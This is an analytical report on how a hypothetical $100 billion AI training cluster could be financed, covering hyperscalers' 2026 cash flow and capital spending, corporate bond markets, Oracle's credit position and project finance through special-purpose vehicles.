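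A developer cannot keep increasing its share of the world's computing indefinitely. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing between them and grow a third faster than the total. They have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. To keep growing fourfold a year after that, they would need the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, growth in training compute has to slow to the growth rate of the world's total computing.

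The model cluster is well short of that limit. OpenAI's internal forecast is that its data-centre capacity will be in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, the model cluster's 2.3 GW would be 19% of it, a smaller share than GPT-4.5 probably took, so a run that filled the model cluster would not be unusual for a developer of that size. The difficulty is financing the other 9.7 GW, which would cost about $420 billion at the model cluster's price per gigawatt and account for most of the money the developer needs.

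A developer's largest training run does not have to grow every year. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's R&D computing costs were on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A developer can also spread a run over several sites, as Google did with Gemini Ultra. A run that needs $100 billion of equipment could then use several smaller data centres, each with its own lenders. The total financing would be the same, but no single site would need all of it.

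### What the cluster does after the run

An owner can finance a cluster that one training run occupies for only a few months because the chips have other uses for the rest of their lives. The owner can use them to run experiments, train the next model or answer users' requests, or rent them to another company.

xAI built Colossus 1, in Memphis, in 122 days to train its Grok 3 model. It was the world's largest AI data centre from September 2024 until June 2025, but by May 2026 the largest was more than twice its size. That month, Epoch AI reported that xAI had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. A year's rent at that rate would be about twice the cost of the hardware in Colossus 1 as of March 2025, although the site has since grown and the rent also covers part of Colossus 2.

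A lender should be careful about applying that price to the model cluster, because Anthropic was short of computing, the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30% during the year, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. The deal is better evidence that a training cluster can have a second use than of how much that use will earn in 2030.

The model cluster would soon need work other than the largest training runs. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. If that continues, two years after the model cluster opens, the newest site will have about ten times its computing power, and the largest runs will have moved elsewhere. The owner counted on six years of use from the servers, so for the remaining four years most of their income would have to come from smaller training jobs and from users.

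Some of the equipment is less useful for inference than for training. A training run needs tens of thousands of chips or more to exchange results constantly, while a much smaller group can answer a user's request. Some of the roughly $13 billion of networking in the model cluster would therefore probably earn little after the last large run. But training and inference are becoming more alike. To train a reasoning model, a developer has it attempt huge numbers of problems, which is inference, and then trains it on the results.

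If a cluster serves users between training runs, the developer has to serve those users from other chips when the next run begins. It is simpler to build a new cluster for each generation of models and keep the old one for serving users, but then the developer has to finance a new cluster every time.

Some owners can arrange the second use more easily than others. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle already sell computing to thousands of customers. Together with Meta, they owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. An SPV that owns one cluster and leases it to one laboratory has no such customers. If the laboratory leaves, the SPV has to find another tenant large enough to take 2.3 GW, and the few companies that large may be building their own clusters.

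## Paying from the cash flow of the largest technology companies

The companies best placed to keep a cluster busy after a training run also have the most money to build one. Until early 2025, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle paid for almost all their data centres from their own cash flow. By late 2026, most of them were spending more on data centres than the cash their businesses generated. They can still afford a $100 billion cluster, but most of them would have to raise money from investors to add one to their existing plans.

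### Reading a hyperscaler's accounts

*Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet generated $42.3 billion of operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, so its free cash flow was −$9.1 billion. The company also raised $28.7 billion by selling notes (a form of bond) and $12.4 billion by selling new shares. The total of $41.1 billion covered the shortfall and left $32 billion for other purposes.

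In the same quarter, Alphabet's operating income rose 30% to $40.6 billion. Profit can rise while cash runs out because depreciation spreads the cost of a chip over several years. Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the quarter, about a sixth of its capex, and most of the remaining capex will reduce its profits later. Each $200 billion of capex adds about $25 billion a year of depreciation, or $6 billion a quarter, if it is split between chips and buildings as in the model cluster (arithmetic). Alphabet's profits could absorb the depreciation from one year of such spending even if the new equipment earned nothing, but the depreciation from several years of it would use up most of those profits.

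Net income is a poorer guide than operating income to the cash a company has to spend, because it includes changes in the value of shares in other companies. Amazon reported net income of $30.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026, which included a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its investments in Anthropic. Amazon can't use that gain to pay for chips unless it sells the shares.

A single quarter's operating cash flow can also be misleading. Alphabet's fell 13% from a year earlier, partly because the company paid a $5.2 billion European fine, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. Alphabet also added $3.2 billion to its inventory, apparently for the TPU systems it sells to customers. Without those two items, free cash flow would have been about −$0.7 billion (calculated). The fine is a one-off, but the inventory may keep growing with TPU sales.

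### The latest figures

The figures for the other companies come from Amazon (2026), Financial Times reporting relayed by Finance.ua, and GlobalData's analysis in Gibson (2026), *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence*. Oracle's capex guidance comes from ServerNews (2026), *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры*.

| Company | Operating cash flow, latest quarter | Capex, latest quarter | Free cash flow, latest quarter | Free cash flow, longer period | Capex guidance for 2026 |
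|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $43.8B | $77.3B | −$33.5B | −$42.4B (12 months) | about $220B |
| Alphabet | $42.3B | $51.4B | −$9.1B | $19.7B (12 months) | $195–205B |
| Microsoft | — | $45.2B | $18.6B | — | $170B |
| Meta | $32.8B | $34.9B | −$2.1B | $13.8B (9 months) | $135–145B |
| Oracle | — | — | −$5.4B | negative (year to May 2026) | $90–95B (year to May 2027) |

(The quarters end in September, except Oracle's, which ends in August. Operating cash flow for Amazon and Meta is arithmetic, and the nine-month period for Meta is an inference. Dashes mark figures that these sources do not give.)

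Fitzgerald puts the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $62.4 billion for the twelve months to September, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Amazon and Alphabet had a combined free cash flow of negative $22.7 billion, so Microsoft and Meta must have generated about $85 billion between them.

The companies' reserves also differ. Alphabet ended September with $265.1 billion of cash and marketable securities. Its long-term debt was $125.1 billion, up from $21.6 billion a year earlier, according to ServerNews' *Alphabet не оправдала ожиданий инвесторов по выручке и прибыли*. Amazon had net debt of $157.7 billion, including leases, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Amazon (Q3 Results)*. FactSet (2026) puts the total debt of all five companies at about $700 billion in mid-2026.

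Spending will rise again in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald also quotes the word "accelerate", presumably from Microsoft or Meta. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion together. Some press reports put Alphabet's spending alone at $300 billion, but the company has not named a figure. Its finance chief promised details with the fourth-quarter results, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*.

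Alphabet has to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its 2026 guidance. If its operating cash flow matches the $52 billion of a year earlier, it will fall $11 billion to $21 billion short of that spending. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025 and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, still expects to spend $220 billion in 2026. But GlobalData's figures suggest that Amazon had already spent about $176 billion by the end of September. That would leave about $44 billion for the fourth quarter, compared with $77 billion in the third, so Amazon either paid for a lot of equipment early or will exceed $220 billion.

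### Why published totals differ

Published totals for 2026 range from about $690 billion to nearly $800 billion, partly because they cover different companies and periods. FactSet's lower figure is the cash capex of all five companies in their 2026 financial years, which end on different dates. Its higher figure is their guidance for calendar 2026, including finance leases and customers' prepayments. Fitzgerald's total of $720 billion to $740 billion leaves out Oracle.

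A capital spending total shows how much capacity a company is adding if it includes finance leases, and how much cash the company is spending if it doesn't. For the third quarter, the Financial Times counted $207 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, and Fitzgerald counted $210 billion. Amazon accounts for almost all of the difference. Its spending is $75.8 billion in the first total and $78.7 billion in the second, which includes finance leases.

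Microsoft relies on leases more than the others do. Its $45.2 billion of capex seems to include them, since Fitzgerald's total adds up only with that figure. Microsoft's operating cash flow was therefore probably less than $63.8 billion, the sum of its capex and free cash flow. The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026) compares $37.5 billion of Microsoft's capex in an earlier quarter, including finance leases, with $35.8 billion of operating cash flow. Microsoft had yet to pay for most of the leased equipment, so the comparison does not show that it spent more cash than it generated.

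Microsoft's guidance of $170 billion could refer to calendar 2026 or to its financial year, which runs from July 2026 to June 2027. Spending so far suggests the calendar year. Subtracting the other three companies' spending from Fitzgerald's total for the first nine months of 2026 leaves about $120 billion for Microsoft. If the guidance is for the calendar year, Microsoft has about $50 billion left for the fourth quarter, slightly more than it spent in the third. If it is for the financial year, it averages about $42 billion a quarter, so Microsoft would have to cut its spending while its rivals increased theirs. ServerNews dates the $170 billion to 2027, but it also dates Alphabet's 2026 guidance to 2027, so its dates are not much help.

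### When capex overtook cash flow

The June 2026 projection by Epoch AI had capex overtaking operating cash flow around the third quarter of the year. Epoch AI took both figures from the five companies' regulatory filings for each quarter from the second of 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, to the first of 2026. It then fitted a constant growth rate to each series. Capex had been growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%. If those rates continue, the ratio between them changes like this:

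capex ÷ operating cash flow after t years = ratio today × (1.70 / 1.23)^t

The fraction in brackets is about 1.38, so a company that spends 72% of its operating cash flow on capex would spend all of it a year later and 138% of it the year after that.

The third-quarter results match the projection for the group. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had a combined free cash flow of about −$26 billion (our calculation), and Oracle's was also negative in its latest quarter. The projections for individual companies were less accurate. Epoch AI's trends had free cash flow turning negative around the first quarter of 2027 at Alphabet and around the third at Meta. But Alphabet's was already −$5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, its first negative quarter in 22 years as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. Meta's turned negative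 a year early, for the first time since the company went public in 2012. Amazon's turned negative roughly when projected, and Microsoft's is not projected to do so until 2028.

The trend matters more than the exact quarter of the crossing. Epoch AI found that starting the cash-flow trend at a different date moved the crossing between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, and that adjusting for seasonality delayed it by about a quarter. Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year, so its free cash flow could turn positive in the fourth quarter without any lasting improvement. Its twelve-month free cash flow, which avoids this seasonal effect, fell from $11.2 billion for 2025 to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026 and −$42.4 billion in the year to September.

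Epoch AI did not model the extra cash the new data centres would bring in. That cash could slow or reverse the trend. Amazon's operating cash flow grew 29% in the year to September, faster than the group's trend, while Alphabet's grew 13% over the first nine months of 2026. Even strong growth may not close the gap soon. A Reuters analysis from July, reported by The Next Web, found that the five companies' capex was forecast to rise by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027 and their operating cash flow by $340 billion, or $1.57 of extra capex for each extra dollar of operating cash flow.

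### What a company can do next

A company whose capex exceeds its cash flow can borrow, which the next section covers, but it also has other options.

Alphabet can cover its shortfall from savings, which would last about seven years at the third-quarter rate (our calculation). But the shortfall is growing, and the savings may be worth less when Alphabet needs them. They presumably include shares in SpaceX, which went public in June. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its equity investments in the third quarter, partly because SpaceX's share price fell.

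A company can free up cash for chips by no longer buying back its own shares. Alphabet bought back none in the third quarter, though it had bought some a year earlier. Stopping buybacks doesn't change free cash flow, which is calculated before them. Once a company has stopped, it has no more buybacks to cut.

Cutting staff would cover only a small share of capex. Microsoft has offered voluntary departure to about 60,000 workers, according to Finance.ua. If 10,000 of them left and each had cost $300,000 a year, Microsoft would save $3 billion a year, less than 2% of its capex guidance, before subtracting what it paid them to leave.

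Selling shares can raise far more. In June 2026, Alphabet announced an $80 billion share sale and increased it a day later to $84.75 billion, which FactSet describes as the largest ever by a listed company. Only $44.75 billion of that, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, is for general purposes such as AI capex. Alphabet will raise the other $40 billion by selling shares gradually on the stock market, mainly to cover the taxes due when employees receive shares as pay. It would otherwise have paid those taxes from its own cash, so these sales indirectly free money for data centres.

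Alphabet never has to repay shareholders, and it can cut their dividends if business is bad. But selling new shares leaves existing shareholders with a slightly smaller part of the company. The full sale equals 2% to 3% of Alphabet's market value in October (arithmetic), so Alphabet could probably repeat it. Oracle, a much smaller company, is also selling shares to pay for its data centres.

A company can also lease a data centre that someone else has paid for, replacing a large initial payment with years of rent. FactSet estimates that the five companies have about $820 billion of lease commitments that do not yet appear as debts on their balance sheets. Oracle's commitments run for 15 to 19 years and total almost three times its planned capex for the year to May 2027. Meta has used joint ventures for a similar purpose. Leasing keeps free cash flow higher at the start, but the rent still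 has to come from future earnings, which makes Microsoft's positive free cash flow less reassuring.

Finally, a company can rent out chips it had planned to use itself. Meta's chief executive has said a cloud business is "definitely on the table". FactSet warns that a company might find it hard to take those chips back if it later needed them for its own models.

### Alphabet's freedom to cut

Existing contracts limit how quickly a hyperscaler can cut back on building if it runs short of cash. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). They cover chips, servers, electricity and video rights, and some run past 2031. Alphabet had also signed $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not yet started.

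The purchase commitments equal about five years of Alphabet's operating cash flow at its recent rate of roughly $180 billion a year. Spread evenly over five years, the payments would be $185 billion a year, not far below Alphabet's capex guidance for 2026. The comparison is rough because some of the money is for electricity, video rights and equipment that Alphabet will resell. The payments are also unlikely to be even, since orders for chips probably fall due sooner than contracts for electricity. If they do, Alphabet has less freedom to cut spending in the next two years and more after that. To cut deeply before then, it would have to renegotiate, delay deliveries, resell what it had bought, or pay penalties.

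Some of the money should come from customers who have already signed contracts. Google Cloud has $561 billion of signed contracts that it has not yet counted as revenue, and Alphabet expects to count more than 55% of that, or over $300 billion, within two years. Alphabet must first pay its operating costs out of this revenue, and some of the customers are AI laboratories that themselves depend on investors. Alphabet has also guaranteed $98.5 billion of other companies' payments for data centres and power equipment, and it is most likely to have to pay when its own cloud business is also weak.

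Spending is also harder to cut because a growing share goes to processors and servers, which must be replaced sooner than buildings just to maintain capacity. FactSet expects them to make up about 60% of the hyperscalers' capex in 2026, up from 43% in 2022. Replacing the model cluster's $65 billion of servers and networking every six years would cost about $11 billion a year.

All this makes Alphabet more likely to build what it has already ordered. A new $100 billion cluster is less certain to be built, because in a downturn Alphabet would first cut projects it had not yet signed contracts for.

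### The model cluster in a hyperscaler's budget

If Alphabet built the model cluster over two years, it would spend an average of $50 billion a year, or a quarter of its 2026 capex.

| Company | 2026 capex guidance, midpoint | Share taken by $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220B | 23% |
| Alphabet | $200B | 25% |
| Microsoft | $170B | 29% |
| Meta | $140B | 36% |
| Oracle | $92.5B | 54% |

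(The shares are arithmetic. Oracle's guidance is for the year to May 2027.)

Most of the spending would come late, because a builder needs the chips only when the buildings are nearly ready. If Alphabet spread the $35 billion for buildings and power over both years and bought all the servers in the second, it would spend $17.5 billion in the first year and $82.5 billion in the second. The second year's spending would be about 41% of its 2026 capex. These shares will fall as budgets grow. Estimates collected by FactSet show the five companies' combined capex passing $900 billion by their 2028 financial years, and the cluster's average of $50 billion a year would be less than 6% of that.

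If the cluster is part of Alphabet's existing plan, the company needs no extra money but has less capacity for its cloud customers, many of whom have already signed contracts. If the cluster is an addition, Alphabet has no spare cash flow to pay for it. At the third quarter's rate, its shortfall is already about $36 billion a year, and the cluster would raise it to $86 billion. That is a lot to ask of investors every year, but Alphabet raised $41 billion from notes and shares in the third quarter, and two similar quarters a year would nearly cover the shortfall.

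### Profits without a cushion

The case for confidence is that the businesses paying for the data centres are doing well. Amazon's third-quarter operating margin was 13.9%, its highest ever, and sales at its cloud division grew 39%. Operating income at Google Cloud more than tripled, to $11.1 billion. Jassy told Amazon's investors, "We can fund this plan." Hargreaves Lansdown agrees that Amazon's balance sheet has room for more debt, and for now considers the borrowing something to watch. Amazon has also recovered from negative free cash flow before. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* reports that the figure was −$23.5 billion in the year to June 2022 and was positive again by 2025.

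That precedent is only partly comforting, because the current shortfall is nearly twice as large and Amazon plans to spend even more in 2027. Analysts expect Alphabet's free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*. Two years ago, a hyperscaler could have kept building through a bad year by using cash that would otherwise have gone to shareholders, but most of that cash now goes into data centres. If AI revenue disappoints, these companies will need more money from investors, who will be less willing to provide it.

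Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft could each still build the model cluster, because their profits make it relatively easy to raise money. Meta would have to commit over a third of its 2026 capex to the project. Oracle's capex reached 174% of its operating cash flow in the year to May 2026, so it could build the cluster only if lenders and shareholders paid for most of it.

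## Borrowing on a company's own credit

A company that wants to spend more than its cash flow can sell bonds. A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. The company promises to repay the face value on a set date, called the maturity, and to pay interest on it, called the coupon, every year until then.

Most hyperscaler bonds are unsecured, so investors have a claim on the whole company but not on any particular data centre. If Alphabet built a cluster with bond money and the cluster earned nothing, Alphabet would still owe the interest and could pay it from advertising revenue. Lenders therefore care more about the company's accounts than about the cluster.

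The coupon is fixed, but the bond's price changes with the yield, which is the yearly return investors want:

price = C/(1 + y) + C/(1 + y)^2 + … + (C + F)/(1 + y)^n

Here C is the yearly coupon, F the face value, y the yield and n the number of years left. A ten-year bond with a face value of $1,000 and a coupon of $50 is worth $1,000 at a yield of 5%, but only $926 at 6%. So if a company that borrows repeatedly has to offer a higher yield on its next bonds, the investors who bought its last ones lose money, at least on paper.

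### Interest rates in late 2026

The yield on a company's bonds is the yield on US Treasury bonds plus a spread. Ten-year Treasuries yielded 5.11% in mid-November 2026, according to Trading Economics data cited in *Unternehmensanleihen* (2026), and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Investment-grade technology bonds yielded about 6% on average, 1.4 percentage points more than a year earlier, according to Swissinfo's *Wall Street's AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*.

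Most of that increase probably came from Treasury yields. A Bank of America analyst quoted in *KI-Anleihen* (2026) estimates that spreads on ten-year hyperscaler bonds widened by about 50 basis points during 2026. Spreads for strong industrial companies with no link to AI widened by about 20 basis points, so only about 30 seem specific to the hyperscalers.

High interest rates make a cluster more expensive, but they also attract lenders. Insurers and pension funds often care more about total yield than the spread. Investment-grade spreads narrowed slightly in November, although companies had already sold a record amount of bonds that year.

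### What limits a borrower

Insurers and pension funds are major buyers of investment-grade bonds, and many investors cap how much they lend to one company or industry. A $50 billion fund with a 2% cap can lend Amazon at most $1 billion, whatever yield Amazon offers. *Oracle Anleihe* (2026) cites a September Reuters report that these caps were becoming tight for some companies. Swissinfo notes that some insurers had also reached their limits on data-centre debt.

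Many funds track a bond index or compare their results with one, and an index usually gives more weight to companies with more debt. When a company borrows more, funds that track the index have to buy more of its bonds, but other funds can refuse. The trading firm Citadel Securities expects US technology companies to borrow more than $500 billion for AI chips by 2028. According to 杨 in *美国AI债务融资史无前例*, that would be over 5% of Bloomberg's US investment-grade index, and investors might have to sell other technology, media and telecom bonds to make room.

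A company's credit rating affects the interest rate it pays and who can lend to it. Anthropic has a $15 billion credit line whose interest rate depends on its future rating. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) reports that the company would pay 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark with an A rating and 1.25 points with a BBB- rating. On $100 billion of debt, that difference would cost $500 million a year. Falling below BBB- would be worse, because many investors could no longer hold the company's bonds.

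New bonds also usually have to yield a little more than the company's existing ones, a difference called the new-issue discount. A very large sale may need a bigger discount. SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds in June, and their price immediately fell far enough to stun lenders. Maureen O'Connor, who runs high-grade debt sales at Wells Fargo, says investors start to resist at about $25 billion per sale. Advisers suggest each company sell bonds no more than twice a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Binge Hits a Wall As Global Bond Markets Reach Saturation*.

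As a rule of thumb, two bond sales a year of $25 billion each would raise $50 billion. In early November, Meta sold $25 billion of bonds in dollars and another €9 billion in euros.

### How much the market has lent

Estimates of AI borrowing in 2026 differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly because they count different things. The data company LSEG counts more than $500 billion of AI-related debt by early December, including $279 billion from hyperscalers, according to CNA. JPMorgan counts only investment-grade bonds and estimates $368 billion, according to Mint's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* (2026). Its estimate is worldwide and includes some debt raised against data centres and chips.

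The Federal Reserve's figure is higher. It includes bonds sold only to large institutions under a US rule called 144A, but leaves out some other private placements, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). The Standard's *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* (2026) gives an earlier LSEG count.

| Estimate | What it covers | Period in 2026 | Amount |
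|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, in EconoTimes | Debt related to advanced computing | to October | over $680B |
| LSEG, in CNA | AI-related debt | to early December | over $500B |
| JPMorgan, in Mint | Investment-grade bonds for AI, worldwide | full year | $368B |
| LSEG, in The Standard | Bonds from five hyperscalers | to 4 November | over $370.7B |
| LSEG, in CNA | Bonds from hyperscalers | to early December | $279B |
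| Fitch, in *KI-Anleihen* | Bonds from five hyperscalers in the US | to 11 November | $277B |

The two LSEG figures for hyperscalers conflict because the later one is lower. Reuters reported both and did not explain the difference. The $279 billion figure is probably more accurate, because it is close to the count by the rating agency Fitch. Fitch puts the same companies' bond sales at about $108 billion in 2025 and less than $50 billion a year from 2020 to 2024.

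The market these companies borrow from is much larger. Wells Fargo puts the total value of investment-grade bonds at $15 trillion, a figure that seems to include bonds outside the United States. US companies sold $1.88 trillion of investment-grade bonds between January and 4 November 2026, more than the previous full-year record of $1.86 trillion in 2020.

JPMorgan expects $450 billion of investment-grade AI bonds in 2027, but calls the estimate "highly tentative". It forecasts total US bond sales of $2.1 trillion, including $225 billion from hyperscalers and another $225 billion to finance data centres and chips, according to SBS's *내년 AI발 미 회사채 발행 2천800조 원…사상 최대*. So only about half of the expected AI borrowing seems to be on the hyperscalers' own credit.

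Other forecasters expect hyperscalers to borrow more. Fitch forecasts about $280 billion, assuming that they borrow a quarter of their capex. Goldman Sachs expects bonds to cover 35% of capex, which would be $420 billion if capex reaches Goldman's forecast of $1.2 trillion.

### Whether lenders are near their limit

Wells Fargo thinks the investment-grade market is close to saturation. JPMorgan's strategists also expect debt markets to approach their capacity in 2027. They think hyperscalers will have to put more of their own money into AI, about $2.9 trillion over five years, or an average of $580 billion a year, mostly from cash flow. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could probably afford that, since their combined third-quarter operating cash flow was at most about $730 billion annualized.

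Three months earlier, JPMorgan estimated that hyperscalers could sell about $1.7 trillion more high-grade debt. ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026) reports that the bank blamed the weakness in AI bonds on investors wanting better prices, not on a lack of capacity. This estimate and JPMorgan's later warning can both be right if the $1.7 trillion is what the companies could owe in total and the warning is about how much investors can buy in one year. At $225 billion a year, hyperscalers would need more than seven years to borrow $1.7 trillion.

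Summer bond prices support the more optimistic view, at least for the strongest companies. Investors had to absorb about $75 billion of extra bonds in June and July, and some hyperscaler spreads widened by about 15 basis points before partly recovering, according to 金融界's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026). On $100 billion of new debt, an extra 15 basis points adds $150 million a year in interest, which is a small amount for a hyperscaler. A much larger sale could widen spreads disproportionately, however, once funds start to reach their caps.

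### Which borrowers investors trust

Investors became much more selective in the autumn. In an analysis published on 2 December 2026, Reuters compared the spreads on 110 AI-related bonds maturing between 2029 and 2033 with their levels three months earlier.

| Type of borrower | Median change in spread over three months |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | +15 basis points |
| Major cloud companies | +18 |
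| Chipmakers | +30 |
| Data-centre projects | +118 |
| Oracle | +178 |
| CoreWeave, four unsecured bonds | +557 |

The four strongest hyperscalers could still borrow on nearly the same terms as before, while CoreWeave's bonds yielded around 17.5%. Reuters found that investors were distinguishing companies that already had large earnings from those that depended on future revenue.

These bonds all mature within about seven years, and spreads on longer bonds may have risen more. In November, Meta paid 2.2 percentage points over Treasuries on a bond maturing in 2056, a spread about 0.9 points wider than on a comparable bond in April. Investors who lend for 30 years are relying on what AI will earn long after today's chips are gone. The rating agency S&P has also given Meta's AA- rating a negative outlook, because Meta has fewer ways than its rivals to make money from AI. One downgrade would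 still leave Meta well above BBB-.

### Oracle

Oracle and Alphabet owe almost the same amount, but Oracle earns far less. Oracle had $125.3 billion of notes and other borrowings at the end of August 2026, according to The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity* (2026), and Alphabet had $125.1 billion of long-term debt a month later.

Lenders often compare a company's debt with its EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation). CNA's *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy* (2026) puts Oracle's debt at 4.3 times its EBITDA, using a slightly higher debt figure of $129.5 billion, which implies EBITDA of about $30 billion. Adding Alphabet's third-quarter depreciation to its operating income and annualising the total gives EBITDA of about $196 billion, so Alphabet's debt is roughly 0.64 times its EBITDA (our calculation).

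Oracle's debt has been growing because it spends more on capex than its operations generate in cash. *"Schulden-Inferno" im KI-Rausch* (Kurschat, 2026) reports that in the year to May 2026, Oracle's operations generated $32 billion and it spent $55.7 billion on capex. To cover the $23.7 billion gap, repay old debt and meet other needs, it borrowed $43 billion and raised $5 billion of equity.

S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB- in July, leaving it one step above junk. It raised its forecast for Oracle's spending in the year to May 2027 from about $60 billion to between $90 billion and $95 billion. It also raised its forecast for that year's cash shortfall from $24 billion to about $42 billion, according to Schmal (2026), in *Oracle-Aktie nach Rating-Klatsche im Minus*. In August, Moody's and Fitch still rated Oracle one step higher than S&P.

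S&P forecasts that Oracle's debt will peak at 4.4 times EBITDA, and could downgrade the company again if the ratio stays above 4.5. If EBITDA were $40 billion, that difference would be only $4 billion of debt, which leaves little room for a delay. A Morgan Stanley analyst sees a medium-term risk that Oracle will become a fallen angel, a company that drops from investment grade to junk, partly because it still has to finish its data centres and earn money from them. OpenAI accounts for almost half of the future revenue in Oracle's signed contracts.

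On 2 November, Oracle (2026) announced the terms of $10 billion of new bonds:

| Maturity | Amount | Coupon | Yearly interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $2.00B | 7.000% | $140M |
| 2031 | $1.75B | 7.450% | $130M |
| 2033 | $2.25B | 7.850% | $177M |
| 2037 | $2.50B | 8.000% | $200M |
| 2046 | $1.50B | 8.650% | $130M |

(Yearly interest is arithmetic.)

The weighted average coupon is about 7.77%, so Oracle will pay about $777 million a year in interest. The longest bonds yielded 3.35 percentage points more than Treasuries, close to the 3.48-point average for US junk bonds a few days later, although that average covers bonds of different maturities. The new bonds yielded 0.3 points more than Oracle's existing debt.

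Orders for the bonds peaked at $38 billion, nearly four times the amount on sale. Investors often order more than they expect to receive, so real demand may have been lower, but Oracle could clearly still borrow. Its shareholders were less enthusiastic. Oracle sold $10 billion of new shares at the same time, and its share price fell 9% that day.

Oracle says this $20 billion is all the additional funding it will raise through 2030, and it expects free cash flow to turn positive in the six months to May 2028. But the $20 billion is less than half the shortfall S&P forecasts for the current financial year alone. Staying within that limit therefore probably depends on money Oracle already has and on customers paying for some of the equipment. Oracle expects those customer payments to bring in up to $25 billion this year.

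### The model cluster

If one company paid for the whole $100 billion model cluster with bonds in 2027, those bonds would equal about 22% of the AI bond sales JPMorgan forecasts for that year and 44% of the amount it expects from hyperscalers, but less than 5% of all US investment-grade bond sales. Investors as a group could afford this, but many would reach their limit on lending to that one company.

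Under Wells Fargo's rule of thumb, the company would need four sales over two years. That matches the cluster's construction time but leaves no room to borrow for anything else. If three companies did the same in one year, they would need two-thirds of the $450 billion.

The yearly cost depends less on the borrower's credit than the gap in yields suggests:

| | Strong borrower at 6% | Weak borrower at 7.77% |
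|---|---|---|
| Interest on $100 billion | $6.0B | $7.8B |
| Interest and repayment over the cluster's life | $16.3B | $17.5B |

(All arithmetic. The second row repays the servers and networking over six years and the buildings and power over 20. The strong borrower's rate is the average for investment-grade technology bonds, and the weak borrower's is Oracle's average coupon in November.)

The weaker borrower pays 30% more interest, but its total payments are only about 7% higher, because most of the money repays the cost of the cluster. Counting only interest understates the project's cost. A company normally repays a bond's whole face value at maturity, so it could pay $6 billion a year for six years and still owe the full $100 billion when the servers wear out. It would then have to repay the $65 billion that bought the servers, or refinance it at whatever rate investors wanted. A rate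 two percentage points higher would add $1.3 billion a year in interest, and the company would still need new servers.

Borrowing the $100 billion would raise Alphabet's debt to about 1.15 times its current EBITDA and Oracle's to about 7.5 times. For Oracle to get back to 4.5 times, the cluster would have to add about $20 billion a year of EBITDA, which is roughly the cluster's annual capital charge at an 11% return. The cluster would earn nothing during construction, so Oracle would probably lose its investment-grade rating before it opened.

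## Borrowing against the data centre, the chips or the lease

A company that cannot carry $100 billion of bonds, as Oracle probably could not, can have an SPV borrow instead. This is project finance, which lenders used for power stations and toll roads long before data centres. It works in five steps:

1. A sponsor sets up the SPV and puts in some equity. The sponsor can be the future tenant, an investment firm or both.
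2. The tenant signs a lease, usually before the asset exists.
3. The SPV borrows the rest of the cost. It pledges the building or the chips to its lenders, along with the right to the rent.
4. The SPV builds the data centre or buys the chips.
5. The tenant pays rent. Once the SPV has covered its running costs, it pays interest and principal, and its shareholders get what is left.

If the rent stops, the lenders can take the asset and sell it or look for another tenant. Without a guarantee, they usually have no claim on anything else the sponsor owns. Many of these loans amortise, meaning the SPV repays the principal gradually out of the rent. This suits short-lived chips much better than an ordinary bond does.

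### What lenders check

Lenders measure their safety margin with the debt service coverage ratio:

coverage ratio = rent left after running costs ÷ interest and principal due in the same period

The rating agency KBRA gave a preliminary BBB rating to $14 billion of notes for a project in Michigan. The SPV's income would average 1.13 times its debt payments, so that income could fall by about 12% before the SPV missed a payment.

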